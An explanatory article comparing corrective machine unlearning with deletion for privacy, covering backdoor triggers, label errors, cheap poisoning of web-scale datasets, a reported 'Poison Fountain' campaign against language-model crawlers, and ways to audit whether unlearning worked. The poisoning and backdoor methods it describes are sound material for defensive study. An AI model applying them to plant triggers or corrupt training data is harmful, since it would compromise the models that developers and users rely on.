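# How to judge whether removing bad training data has worked: corrective unlearning compared with deletion for privacy

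## Two reasons to remove data from a trained model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen records from its training data no longer influence it. Cao and Yang (2015) coined the term in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, and they considered uses beyond privacy. One reason to remove data is that people may want their personal data removed. Another is that some training data is wrong, because an attacker planted it or somebody mislabeled it, and it causes the model to make mistakes.

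Most later research focused on deletion for privacy. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) named the removal of bad data to repair a model "corrective unlearning" and argued that it should be treated separately from deletion for privacy, partly because developers rarely find all the bad data.

### What training leaves behind

The models in this research are mostly image classifiers, programs that take in a picture and return one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, give the standard account of how one comes about. A neural network is a function F with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written Θ. For an image x it returns a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer. Training uses a set of images x_i with labels z_i. A loss function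 L measures how far the model's answer on each image lies from that image's label, and the training algorithm looks for the parameters that make the total loss smallest:

Θ* = arg min over Θ of Σ_i L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i)

The search proceeds in small steps. The algorithm takes a random batch of images, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and moves on to the next batch. Afterwards, developers measure accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labeled images kept out of training. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a training label is correct, so if a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", the adjustments push the model toward classifying that photograph as a dog.

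After training, a developer can erase a photograph from every disk without changing the model's answers. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) points out that deleting someone's training data leaves the model's parameters unchanged unless the developer retrains it. Cao and Yang give an everyday example. A member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched Google for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. News about the show kept appearing on the lab member's phone, even after he had deleted the search from his history.

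Subtracting the record's contribution from the parameters is also difficult. Shrishak (2025) lists the obstacles in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report for the European Data Protection Board. Each training step starts from the parameters that all earlier steps produced, so one record's effect on the parameters changes every later update. Nobody knows how a particular record changed the parameters of a deep network, and the best methods for estimating this take a lot of computation. Training also orders and groups the data randomly, so two runs on identical data can produce different models.

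Developers can always delete the record and train again from scratch, but this can take a lot of time and computation. Cao and Yang reported that retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, to remove one bad sample took over a day. Their method took less than a second, but it requires a learning algorithm that uses the data only through a few sums, so that a developer can subtract one record's term from each. This suits simpler learning algorithms such as naive Bayes.

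### Withdrawn data and wrong data

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) begin *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them had received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had asked researchers to stop using their data. By then researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the records. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, which Shrishak takes to cover the data's influence on a trained model as well as the stored copy. Ginart and colleagues write that if a model was trained on data from n patients and one withdraws, the updated model should look as if it had been trained on the other n − 1. Researchers call this standard retrain indistinguishability.

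A record withdrawn for privacy may have nothing wrong with it. A patient's scan may be sharp and correctly labeled, and the model will often get slightly worse without it. The deletion request also determines which records must be removed.

A developer who discovers bad data wants to remove it to improve the model, and has no need to hide that the bad records ever existed. Cao and Yang give the example of an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. An attacker who slips crafted records into its training data can make it miss real attacks or overwhelm its operators with false alarms. In one case they cite, mislabeling 3% of the training data made detection significantly worse. The developer also has no complete list of the bad records. Goel and colleagues say the problem usually comes to light some time after training, when an internal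 check or a tip-off exposes part of it.

As a running example, suppose a developer has trained a classifier on 50,000 images, 500 of which are bad. An audit finds 400 of the bad images, and the other 100 stay in the data.

| Term | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set | S_tr | 50,000 images |
| Manipulated set: all the bad records, found or not | S_m | 500 images |
| Identified set: the records handed over for removal | S_f | 400 images |
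| Retained data: what remains without the identified set | S_tr ∖ S_f | 49,600 images, 100 of them bad |
| Identified fraction: size of S_f divided by size of S_m | α | 400 / 500 = 0.8 |

The symbols and the first two sizes come from Goel and colleagues, whose main poisoning experiment corrupts 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. "Manipulated" covers honest mistakes as well as attacks. Many other papers call the identified set the "forget set". *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) calls α the discovery rate. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) writes it as γ and notes that repair gets harder as γ shrinks.

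The set-up simplifies by assuming that every identified record is bad, although audits also raise false alarms. It does allow for bad records that go unidentified. A privacy request lists everything to be removed, so α is 1. In the example, α is 0.8, so the remaining bad images still make up about 0.2% of the retained data, and retraining on that data can leave the fault in place.

### Three kinds of bad data

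The harm from the leftover 100 images depends on what is wrong with them. Experiments on corrective unlearning mostly use a backdoor trigger, interclass confusion or random label errors.

A backdoor trigger is a small mark that an attacker adds to some training images while changing their labels to a class the attacker chooses. Goel and colleagues use a patch of white pixels at the bottom right that covers 0.3% of the image (about three pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture), and they label every patched image as class zero, whatever it shows. The network learns to associate the patch with class zero, so anyone who adds the patch to a new photograph of a truck can make the model classify it as class zero.

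Gu and colleagues, who devised this attack, showed that it is hard to detect. In one experiment they marked handwritten digits in the corner and relabeled each marked digit as the next one up. The resulting network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of marked digits. Its average error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained on clean data, so a developer who validates only on ordinary images would have no reason to suspect an attack. They then tried the attack on a street-sign detector. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

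Interclass confusion swaps labels between two classes without changing the images. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues devised it as a test of unlearning methods in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022). For example, a model might be trained on data in which 250 cat photos are labelled "dog" and 250 dog photos are labelled "cat". The model becomes more likely to confuse cats and dogs, including in new photos. If half the photos in each class have the wrong label, the labels no longer distinguish the two classes, and accuracy on new photos of cats and dogs can fall toward 50%.

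Swapping labels between two classes is a weaker manipulation than the trigger. In their 2024 benchmark, Goel and colleagues had to swap labels on 5,000 images, 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, to see the effect clearly. But annotators can also cause this confusion by accident if they misread the instructions for telling two classes apart.

Random label errors follow no pattern: a truck may be labeled "frog" and a horse "ship". A large network can still memorize these errors one at a time. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one. Their networks still fit the training set perfectly or almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on new images. When the team randomized only a share of the labels, the networks again fit all the labels, and test error rose steadily with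 the share randomized.

So the model tends to return the wrong label for the mislabeled images themselves. Schoepf and colleagues claim that the errors do no other damage. That seems a fair rule of thumb for a few hundred errors in 50,000, but it can't be true in general, because test error rose in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Schoepf and colleagues rank the three corruptions by regularity, meaning how much the bad records resemble one another. Random errors are the least regular, interclass confusion is in the middle, and the trigger is the most regular. They recommend measuring regularity with a consistency score, which is how often models trained without a given record predict the label it has in the data. A patched image scores high because the other patched images are enough to teach a model the attacker's label. A truck labeled "frog" by random error scores low because a model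 wouldn't learn that mistake from the rest of the data. This is also why missing a few patched images can matter much more than missing a few random labeling errors.

Natural labelling mistakes are probably closer to interclass confusion than to the purely random errors that are convenient in experiments. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had people check suspected label errors in ten widely used data sets and found that the errors were mostly systematic. For example, an annotator is more likely to label a tiger "cheetah" than "CD player".

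### Why some bad records stay hidden

The largest datasets collected from the web contain billions of samples, too many for anyone to check by hand, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. An attacker needs to control very few of them. The researchers studied LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images that is distributed as a list of web addresses, so anyone who trains on it has to download the images afresh. Some of the domains on the list have since expired, and anyone can buy one and serve different images from it. The researchers calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of the set, or about 40,000 images, for $60. Earlier attacks had worked with as little as 0.001% of the data.

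In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale data set. By January 2026 a project was openly recruiting website owners for one, asking them to hide links to poisoned data where AI companies' crawlers would collect it (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The poisoned data is faulty computer code aimed at language models. It is unclear how many owners will join and whether the companies can filter out the code.

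Honest mistakes are just as hard to find. Northcutt and colleagues examined QuickDraw, a set of 50.4 million sketches. Their algorithm flagged 6.8 million labels as suspect, far too many for people to check, so they had crowd workers review a random 2,500. The workers confirmed 1,870 errors, which suggests that about 5.1 million of the flagged labels are wrong. A developer who removed only the confirmed errors would have an identified fraction of about 0.0004. Removing every flagged sketch would catch millions more errors, but it would also discard some 1.7 million correctly labeled sketches and leave in any errors the algorithm missed.

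Goel and colleagues suggest a more modest audit, in which the developer draws records at random from the whole training set and inspects them carefully. Every bad record has the same chance of being drawn, so the sample contains the different varieties of bad record in roughly their true proportions. In the running example, a developer who inspected 5,000 of the 50,000 images would find about 50 of the 500 bad ones, give or take about seven. The developer could scale that up to estimate that there are 500 bad images in total, but the sample would not help locate the other 450.

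α roughly equals the share of the data that people inspect, so reaching 0.8 this way means inspecting 40,000 images. In a collection of a billion records, of which 0.01% are poisoned, inspecting 100,000 records would expose about ten of the 100,000 poisoned ones.

A targeted search, such as checking first the labels to which a model assigns the lowest probability, will usually find more bad records per hour of work than a random audit, but it may over-represent glaring errors. A tip-off about one compromised website can also produce a skewed sample. The experiments by Goel and colleagues assume a random sample, so they may overstate how well methods work with a skewed one. Even a random audit works only if the inspectors can recognize bad records, which the makers of subtle triggers try to prevent.

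*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where developers no longer have access to the training data, so they cannot audit it and must work from a small substitute set with the same type of corruption.

A detector trained on the 400 known bad images could well find the remaining 100 if the corruption is a conspicuous white patch. Goel and colleagues doubt that this would work in general, because results in learning theory indicate that the task may be impossible when the known examples are few, the corruption is subtle and each record has many dimensions. Even a tiny CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and their experiments give a developer at most 500 known poisoned images to learn from.

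## What success means when data is deleted for privacy

Training is partly random, so retraining without a patient's record could produce many different models, and an unlearned model has no single one to match. Under the standard set by Ginart and colleagues, a deletion method succeeds if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining from scratch without the record.

### Retrain indistinguishability

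Many later definitions allow a small mismatch. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, based theirs on differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one record in a data set barely changes the probability of any output. Write A for the training algorithm and U for the unlearning method, which starts from the trained model A(S_tr) and removes the identified set S_f. For given values of ε and δ, U meets the standard if both of these hold for every set W of possible models:

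Pr[U(A(S_tr), S_tr, S_f) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S_tr ∖ S_f) ∈ W] + δ

Pr[A(S_tr ∖ S_f) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(S_tr), S_tr, S_f) ∈ W] + δ

Guo and colleagues wrote the inequalities for one record at a time, and *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses the same two-sided comparison for sets of records.

When ε and δ are small, an unlearned model is almost exactly as likely to have any given feature as a model retrained without the deleted records. Suppose 10% of retrained models label a deleted photograph correctly with more than 99% confidence. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the share of unlearned models that do so must lie between about 9.0% and 11.2%, so an observer who checks a model for this feature learns very little about whether the photograph was ever in the training data. With ε = 1, the share could be as high as 27%. When ε and δ are both zero, the probabilities are equal, as Ginart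 and colleagues required. Guo and colleagues describe δ as a limit on the probability that the bound set by ε fails.

The second inequality closes a gap left by the first. Ginart and colleagues sketched an approximate, one-directional version of their standard and noticed that retraining might then sometimes produce models that the deletion method never produces. Anyone who saw such a model could conclude that the developer had retrained from scratch.

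In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a model has probability p under unlearning and q under the reference procedure, the divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the models that unlearning produces. It is zero only if the two procedures give every model the same probability. The researchers also proved that no quantity calculated from the parameters can have a larger divergence than the parameters do. So if the parameters match in distribution, the results of any test of the model will also match in distribution.

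The definitions differ in what they compare the unlearned model with. Ginart and colleagues and Guo and colleagues compare it with a model retrained without the deleted data, S_f. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, in *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021), compare it with a model trained without S_f and then run through the unlearning algorithm with an empty deletion request. Unlearning algorithms often add random noise to the parameters to hide any remaining trace of the deleted records. Under this definition, the developer can leave the noise out of the original training, where it would only lower accuracy.

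Golatkar and colleagues also allow some processing of the reference model. They point out that a method could pass perfectly by replacing every model with the same fixed parameters, but the result would be useless. Both teams therefore consider accuracy as well as indistinguishability.

Some researchers think the standard is stricter than it needs to be. Guo and colleagues concede that weaker guarantees might satisfy data owners. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues that protecting against the most knowledgeable attacker is excessive even in some toy examples, and proposes a definition based on the information the system still holds after a deletion.

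### Why retraining passes, and what it costs

Retraining without S_f meets the standard with ε and δ both at zero, because the inequalities then compare retraining with itself. Ginart and colleagues concluded that the challenge of deletion is computational. Retraining is already a correct deletion method for every learning algorithm, and researchers are looking for one that takes less computation. Sekhari and colleagues note that training a modern model may take weeks and use resources worth millions. Retraining also requires the developer to keep the whole training set, but privacy rules may limit how long they can store raw personal data.

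For a few kinds of model, exact deletion costs almost nothing. A nearest-neighbor classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one, so deleting a stored example finishes the job. Sekhari and colleagues give another case, in which the "model" is just the average of n numbers. If w is the old average and m people withdraw, the new average is

w′ = n/(n − m) · (w − (sum of the withdrawn numbers)/n)

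Suppose 1,000 people each report one flip of a fair coin as 0 or 1, and the average is 0.5. Then 100 people who reported a 1 ask for deletion. The formula gives 1,000/900 × (0.5 − 0.1), or about 0.444. Averaging the remaining 900 reports gives exactly the same result, although it is further from the fair coin's true average of 0.5.

This deletion is still a complete success by the privacy standard, because the 100 people had a right to withdraw their data. When Golatkar and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier without one of its ten classes, error on the full test set rose from 14.4% to 21.1%. To match the retrained model, a model produced by unlearning would have to make about as many mistakes. A developer repairing a model instead judges success by corrected accuracy, which is the share of affected inputs that the model assigns to their true class.

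Developers still want to lose as little accuracy as possible, so Sekhari and colleagues defined a "deletion capacity", the largest number of records a developer can delete while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best achievable. They proved that for some learning problems this capacity is at most a fixed fraction of the data, even if the algorithm can use every remaining record.

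### What erasure law asks for

Erasure law is looser than the mathematical standard. According to CNIL, the French data protection authority, the European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because models can memorize it. But in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, CNIL recognizes that erasing someone from a model is much harder than erasing them from a data set, and allows developers to take disproportionate complexity and cost into account. In *AI and GDPR*, CNIL says that cost or technical impossibility may justify refusing a request in some cases.

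PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that when a developer has to act, the usual remedy is retraining, which the developer can do periodically to handle many requests at once. If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer must put filters or other safeguards on the system's outputs. A filter doesn't change the parameters, so a developer could follow this guidance and still fail the test of retrain indistinguishability.

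American regulators have sometimes gone further. Sekhari and colleagues describe a 2021 Federal Trade Commission order that required a company to delete the models and algorithms it had derived from the data of users who had closed their accounts.

### Practical tests

Checking the two inequalities directly requires knowing the probability of every set of possible models. Golatkar and colleagues got a good approximation for a tiny model by training it 100 times with different random seeds. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) presents the findings of a competition held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It tests larger networks by fixing δ at a small value and estimating ε for each method. Most researchers use tests that need less computation.

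In a membership inference attack, someone tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, so one simple method is to look for unusually high confidence. After a successful deletion, the attack should work no better than it does on a model retrained without the record.

Membership inference is good at finding traces of individual records, but only the traces that the chosen attack can detect. *Unlearning Isn’t Forgetting* introduces an attack that uses a model's predictions on classes related to a deleted one, and it exposed leaks in many leading methods. Membership inference can also miss what a model has generalized from the deleted records. For example, a classifier might lose its extra confidence on one patched training photograph but still give new photographs the label that the patch triggers.

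Another approach is to compare the unlearned model's weights (parameters) with those of a retrained model. A large distance may not mean that unlearning failed, because two retrained models can also have very different weights. Golatkar and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing training runs that use the same random seed.

A small distance can also mislead. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model with one weight for each training record, where a weight is zero if its record was absent from training and nonzero otherwise. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight from 5 to 0.001 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who reads the weight can still tell that the record was there. Thudi, Jia and colleagues point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that different data sets can yield the same model, so even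 a perfect match can't prove which records went into it. They conclude that auditors need to look at the algorithm.

**Distance between outputs.** Researchers most often compare what the models do, for example how many mistakes they make on the deleted records. Golatkar and colleagues deleted 100 images of one class from a CIFAR-10 classifier and averaged the results over three runs:

| Model | Error on the deleted images | Error on test images |
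|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 14.4% |
| Retrained without the 100 images | 19.3% | 14.6% |
| Original, trained further on the retained data | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| Original, with noise added to the weights (their "Fisher" method) | 23.3% | 19.8% |
| Original, with the class removed from the final layer | 100.0% | 21.0% |

The retrained model still classified about four in five of the deleted images correctly, because it had learned about the class from other images. Further training on the retained data left error on the deleted images at zero, which suggests that the model still contained information from them. Removing the class from the final layer erased more than retraining did. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues more generally that, under this definition, a method should remove only the additional knowledge that came from training on the deleted records.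 The paper proposes calling this "untraining", to distinguish it from removing everything a model has learned about a subject.

Overshooting can reveal a deletion. When Golatkar and colleagues gave the deleted images random labels and continued training, the model's confidence on those images fell to about chance, whereas a retrained model's does not. An attacker could then pick out the deleted images more easily than before. The team calls this the "Streisand effect".

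Average error is a crude summary, and Georgiev, Park and colleagues stress that the choice of distance matters a great deal. They propose measuring, for each image, the KL divergence between the margins of unlearned models and those of retrained models. A margin is roughly how far a model's score for the correct class exceeds its scores for the others. This method detects differences in confidence that don't change the final answer, but it requires a collection of retrained models. Any test of outputs can also miss information deeper in the network. For example, a model with one class removed from its final layer never predicts that class, even though its earlier layers are intact.

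**Relearning time.** Researchers can test for this kind of hidden information by training the unlearned model on the deleted records again and counting how many passes through the data it needs to relearn them. In one experiment, Golatkar and colleagues deleted a whole class by adjusting the weights to increase the loss on its images. The resulting model got every deleted image wrong, as a retrained model did. But models treated this way relearned the images very quickly, which suggests that most of the information was still in the weights.

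Relearning time is informative only when compared with that of a model retrained without the deleted data. A model trained on thousands of other cat photographs will learn a deleted one quickly even if it never trained on it before. Slow relearning is weak evidence of success, since an unlearning method could damage the network so badly that it learns everything slowly.

### Goel and colleagues' criticism

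Goel and colleagues challenged this way of evaluating unlearning in their 2022 paper, which introduced the interclass confusion test. In the abstract of the first version, they called indistinguishability from a retrained model unnecessary and infeasible to measure. In the 2023 version, they kept indistinguishability as the goal and instead criticized the proxies for it, chiefly similarity of weights and outputs.

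Their Theorem 1 shows that two models can be close in weights and in test error and still be far apart in robustness (how well they handle altered inputs) and fairness (how evenly they treat different groups). Test error could hide such a difference when the affected group is small. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 100 show people from a small minority. If one model gets 90 of those 100 right, another gets 40, and they do equally well on the rest, their overall accuracy differs by only half a percentage point. Gu and colleagues' backdoored digit classifier is a real example of test error hiding a problem, since its error on ordinary digits did not reveal the attack.

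The theorem proves that such pairs of models exist, but not how often an ordinary deletion produces one. The danger is probably small when a few unrelated people withdraw their photographs, but it is greater when the deleted records have something in common. Goel and colleagues criticize methods that claim to handle any deletion set.

### Planting a property and checking whether it survives

An auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by altering a set of training records so that a model trained on them picks up a distinctive behavior. The auditor then asks the developer to delete those records and checks whether the behavior remains. The auditor knows every record that was altered, so the identified fraction is 1. A model trained without those records should not show the behavior, so the auditor often knows what to expect if the deletion worked, without retraining a model.

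In 2020, Sommer and colleagues proposed using backdoors to check whether a user's data has been deleted. The user adds a private trigger to some of their own pictures, gives those pictures a label of their choice, and later asks for deletion. In a ten-class problem, a model with no trace of those pictures should give the chosen label to roughly 10% of new pictures that carry the trigger. If the user submits 30 new pictures with the trigger, the chance that such a model gives the chosen label to 15 or more is less than one in ten million.

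Interclass confusion can serve the same purpose. The auditor requests deletion of all the mislabeled images and measures how much the model still confuses the two classes. Goel and colleagues compared this test with others by deliberately leaving deletions unfinished. They retrained only the last 1, 10 or 50 layers of a 110-layer network and kept the earlier layers frozen. A sensitive test should give a worse score when fewer layers are retrained.

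When the deleted images made up a whole class, retraining only the last layer was enough to match the score of a fully retrained model, so the test did not detect what the other 109 layers had kept. When they were chosen at random, the test results barely differed between retraining one layer and retraining ten. When they had swapped labels, the model still confused the swapped classes after partial retraining, but less so as more of the network was retrained.

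Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, devised a subtler version that uses random noise. The auditor adds a different pattern of faint noise, ξ, to each of a number of training images and keeps a copy of every pattern. The noise in each pixel comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. After deletion, the auditor takes each original image without its noise and calculates the gradient g, which shows how changing each pixel would change the model's loss. The auditor then measures how well the gradient lines up with the noise:

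T = (g · ξ) / (σ‖g‖)

Here g · ξ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the noise had no influence on the model, ξ is a random pattern unrelated to g, and T follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the noise still influences the model, the average of T moves away from zero. With 500 images, chance would move the average by about 0.045, so an average of 0.2 would be strong evidence that the deletion was incomplete.

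Because each image has its own noise, this measure can detect traces of individual records in a model, which makes it closer to the privacy problem than a shared trigger is. Pawelczyk and colleagues used this and other kinds of poisoning to show that approximate unlearning methods can fail even when the developer has identified all the poisoned data.

An auditor can therefore use a poisoning technique to test a privacy claim. Let W be the set of models that respond to a planted trigger. Suppose the auditor repeats the whole process many times and finds that 1% of retrained models belong to W, compared with 95% of unlearned ones. With δ at zero, the definition's first inequality becomes 0.95 ≤ e^ε × 0.01, so ε must be at least ln 95, or about 4.6. A developer who promised ε = 1 has broken that promise, because it would allow at most 2.7% of unlearned models to respond.

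If deletion fails on planted records, the developer can't excuse the failure by saying those records were unusual, because Guo and colleagues' definition covers every possible data set and every record in it. The definition in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* is narrower. It covers one fixed data set and one fixed set of deleted records, so a failure on planted records would not contradict a claim about other records.

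Passing an audit proves much less than failing one, because the deleted records may still influence the model in ways the auditor didn't test for, even if the trigger no longer works. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that passing the interclass confusion test can't guarantee complete unlearning, and they leave open what score should count as a pass on real data.

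## What success means when data is removed to repair the model

A developer repairing a model mainly needs to know whether it now gives the right answers. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that the meaning of "forgetting" depends on why somebody wants the data removed, and they used a separate measure for each of three purposes.

| Purpose | What counts as success | Measure |
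|---|---|---|
| Removing a bias | The model never gives the labels attached to the deleted records | Error on the deleted records, as high as possible |
| Resolving confusion | The model stops mixing up two classes whose labels got swapped | Errors on images from those two classes, as low as possible |
| Protecting privacy | An attacker cannot tell deleted records from records the model never trained on | Accuracy of a membership inference attack, close to 50% |

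In all three cases the model must also stay accurate on other data, and the method must cost less than retraining.

For confusion between classes A and B, Kurmanji and colleagues adapted two measures from the 2022 paper by Goel and colleagues. IC-Err is the share of images from A and B that the model gets wrong in any way. Fgt-Err is narrower and counts only the mix-ups between the two:

Fgt-Err = (images of A classified as B) + (images of B classified as A)

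In one experiment, researchers swapped half the labels between two classes and trained a network on the result. On 200 test images from those classes, the network made an average of 92 mix-ups. Retraining without the mislabeled images cut this to about 18, while further training on the correctly labeled images alone left about 79.

For privacy, the error on deleted records should be only as high as it would be after retraining, because unusually high error can reveal a deletion. A method that resolves confusion well can therefore still make privacy worse than if nothing had been deleted. The team's own method, SCRUB, pushes a model's outputs on the deleted records away from their original values and holds its other outputs steady. It resolved the confusion about as well as retraining did, with about 20 mix-ups. But when the researchers used it to delete 100 ordinary images of one class, an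 attacker could pick out the deleted images with 78% accuracy, compared with 65% before the deletion and 54% after retraining. To reduce the attacker's accuracy to 59%, they had to add a step that goes back to an earlier saved version of the model with lower error on the deleted images.

The bias measure is the least convincing of the three. Kurmanji and colleagues tested it by deleting ordinary images from a class, so they were treating high error on correctly labeled pictures as a sign that a bias had been removed. High error on bad labels is also a weak sign of repair, because avoiding the wrong label guarantees the right one only when there are two classes. If an attacker has added a patch to a picture of a truck and labeled it "airplane", a model that now calls it a frog no longer gives the attacker's answer, but it is still wrong.

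Accuracy on new images is a more direct measure. Warnecke and colleagues had already used it in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), where they flipped labels between pairs of classes such as "cat" and "truck" and then tried to undo the damage. None of their methods undid it completely.

### The objective of corrective unlearning

Kurmanji and colleagues gave their unlearning methods every mislabeled image. In 2024 Goel and colleagues defined an objective for the harder case where the developer has found only some of the bad data.

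A corrective method U starts with the trained model M_o, the full training set S_tr and the identified set S_f, and it returns a corrected model:

M_u = U(M_o, S_tr, S_f)

The developer may not know whether an attacker planted a trigger or an annotator misread the instructions, so the identified records, S_f, are the only information the method has about what is wrong with the data. Goel and colleagues therefore assume that S_f is a random sample of the manipulated set, S_m, because a skewed sample would reflect only part of the problem.

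The affected domain, D_m, contains all the inputs on which the bad data makes the model do worse. It can be much larger than the set of bad training records. For a backdoor trigger, it includes any picture that carries the trigger patch, including pictures taken after training. If cats and dogs have swapped labels, it includes all pictures of cats and dogs. According to Schoepf and colleagues, random label errors mostly affect the mislabeled images themselves, so they check for "healing", which means that the model now gives those images their true labels.

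Goel and colleagues then define two accuracies. In both, x is an input and y is its true label:

Corrected accuracy: Acc_corr(U, α) = Pr[M_u(x) = y, given that x is in D_m]

Retain accuracy: Acc_retain(U, α) = Pr[M_u(x) = y, given that x is not in D_m]

Patched photographs hardly ever occur naturally, so the researchers add the patch to ordinary test images and keep the true labels. They measure accuracy both with and without the patch because a method could disable a trigger by damaging the whole network. They report the two figures separately because the affected inputs may be so few that overall accuracy would barely change if the repair worked.

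Both accuracies depend on α, the identified fraction. Goel and colleagues run each method with 10% of the bad records identified, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and prefer methods whose accuracy rises early. The target for both figures is the clean reference model, which they get by training from scratch without any of the manipulated set:

U* = A(S_tr ∖ S_m)

One way to compare methods is by how large α must be before corrected accuracy reaches 90% of the clean reference model's. This threshold is stricter for some faults than for others. Suppose the clean reference model classifies 90% of patched images correctly and the backdoored model 10%. The threshold is then 81%, so a method must recover 71 of the 80 lost percentage points, or 89% of the loss. If swapped labels have lowered accuracy on cats and dogs from 80% to 50%, the threshold is 72%, and a method needs to recover only 22 of the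 30 lost points, or 73%. The recovery rate avoids this unevenness because it measures the share of the lost accuracy that a method restores.

The definition works best when the affected domain is easy to describe. In a targeted attack, the attacker may want the model to misclassify a few images, and a developer who doesn't know which ones cannot measure corrected accuracy on them. An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy everywhere, so there are no unaffected inputs for measuring retain accuracy. Goel and colleagues say that both kinds of attack may need their own objectives.

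### How repair differs from deletion for privacy

Goel and colleagues name three differences between the two tasks. One is that bad data is incorrect, whereas a withdrawn record may simply be private. Removing bad records should raise accuracy in the affected domain and may raise it elsewhere. Some privacy methods push the model toward giving every class the same probability on deleted records. This is useless as a repair, because the model should still label a patched photograph of a truck as a truck.

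Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, tested whether removing bad data helps. They used Food-101N, a collection of about 310,000 food photographs, roughly 20% of them mislabeled. Retraining without the photographs flagged as mislabeled raised accuracy from 71.3% to 74.2%, though they ran this experiment only once.

Santana and Cordeiro found the opposite with "open-set" noise, meaning pictures that belong to none of the model's classes. They replaced 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images with such pictures and gave them random CIFAR-10 labels. The model scored 95.1% on ordinary test images, and retraining without the open-set pictures lowered that to 91.0%. They suggest that the pictures had still taught the network something useful about images in general, and that retraining suffered from having less data. They report the same 95.1% starting accuracy when only 30% of the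 images are open-set, which is odd, so the direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its size.

This is a problem with using the clean reference model as a target. Losing training data hardly matters in the running example, where 500 of the 50,000 images are bad. When much of the data is bad, a good repair might do better than the clean reference model, and a developer might do best to leave in some of the wrongly labeled pictures.

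The two goals also differ in their reference model. For privacy, retraining without the identified set is already correct, and the challenge is computational. In a repair, the retained data still contains bad records whenever α is below 1, so a method that imitates retraining on that data may reproduce the fault. Schoepf and Foster (2024) make the same point in *Potion*, a paper on removing backdoor triggers. A faster computer would not help, because the developer doesn't know which records to leave out. Goel and colleagues say this adds a statistical problem to the computational one, since the developer has to infer the whole fault from a sample. Only researchers who planted the bad data themselves can train the clean reference model.

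The remaining difference is that nobody needs to keep the removed records secret. A developer can store the 400 identified images, study them and train on them again with corrected labels. It doesn't matter if an outsider can work out which images they were. Methods with formal privacy guarantees often give up accuracy to prevent this, which is unnecessary when the goal is to repair the model. Mozafari and colleagues likewise say that corrective unlearning needs no guarantee for each deleted record, and Santana and Cordeiro deliberately left membership inference out of their study.

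### Four models that pass or fail each standard

Four hypothetical repairs of the running example show that a model can meet either standard without meeting the other. The training set has 50,000 images, 500 of which carry a patch and the label "airplane". Suppose an incomplete audit misses 100 of these bad images, and those 100 are enough to keep the backdoor working. All four repaired models, like the clean reference model, classify about 90% of ordinary photographs correctly.

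| What the developer did | Bad images identified | Patched test photographs classified correctly | Accuracy of membership attack | Privacy | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the bad images | 500 | 90% | 50% | Pass | Pass |
| Retrained without the identified images | 400 | 10% | 50% | Pass | Fail |
| Corrected the labels of the identified images and trained further | 400 | 88% | 65% | Fail | Pass |
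| Trained briefly on the retained data | 400 | 12% | 65% | Fail | Fail |

The numbers are invented. The membership attacker tries to tell the identified images from new images that carry the same patch, so 50% is chance. The new images need the patch because, as Kurmanji and colleagues warn, an attacker can easily separate two groups of images that look different without learning which ones the model trained on.

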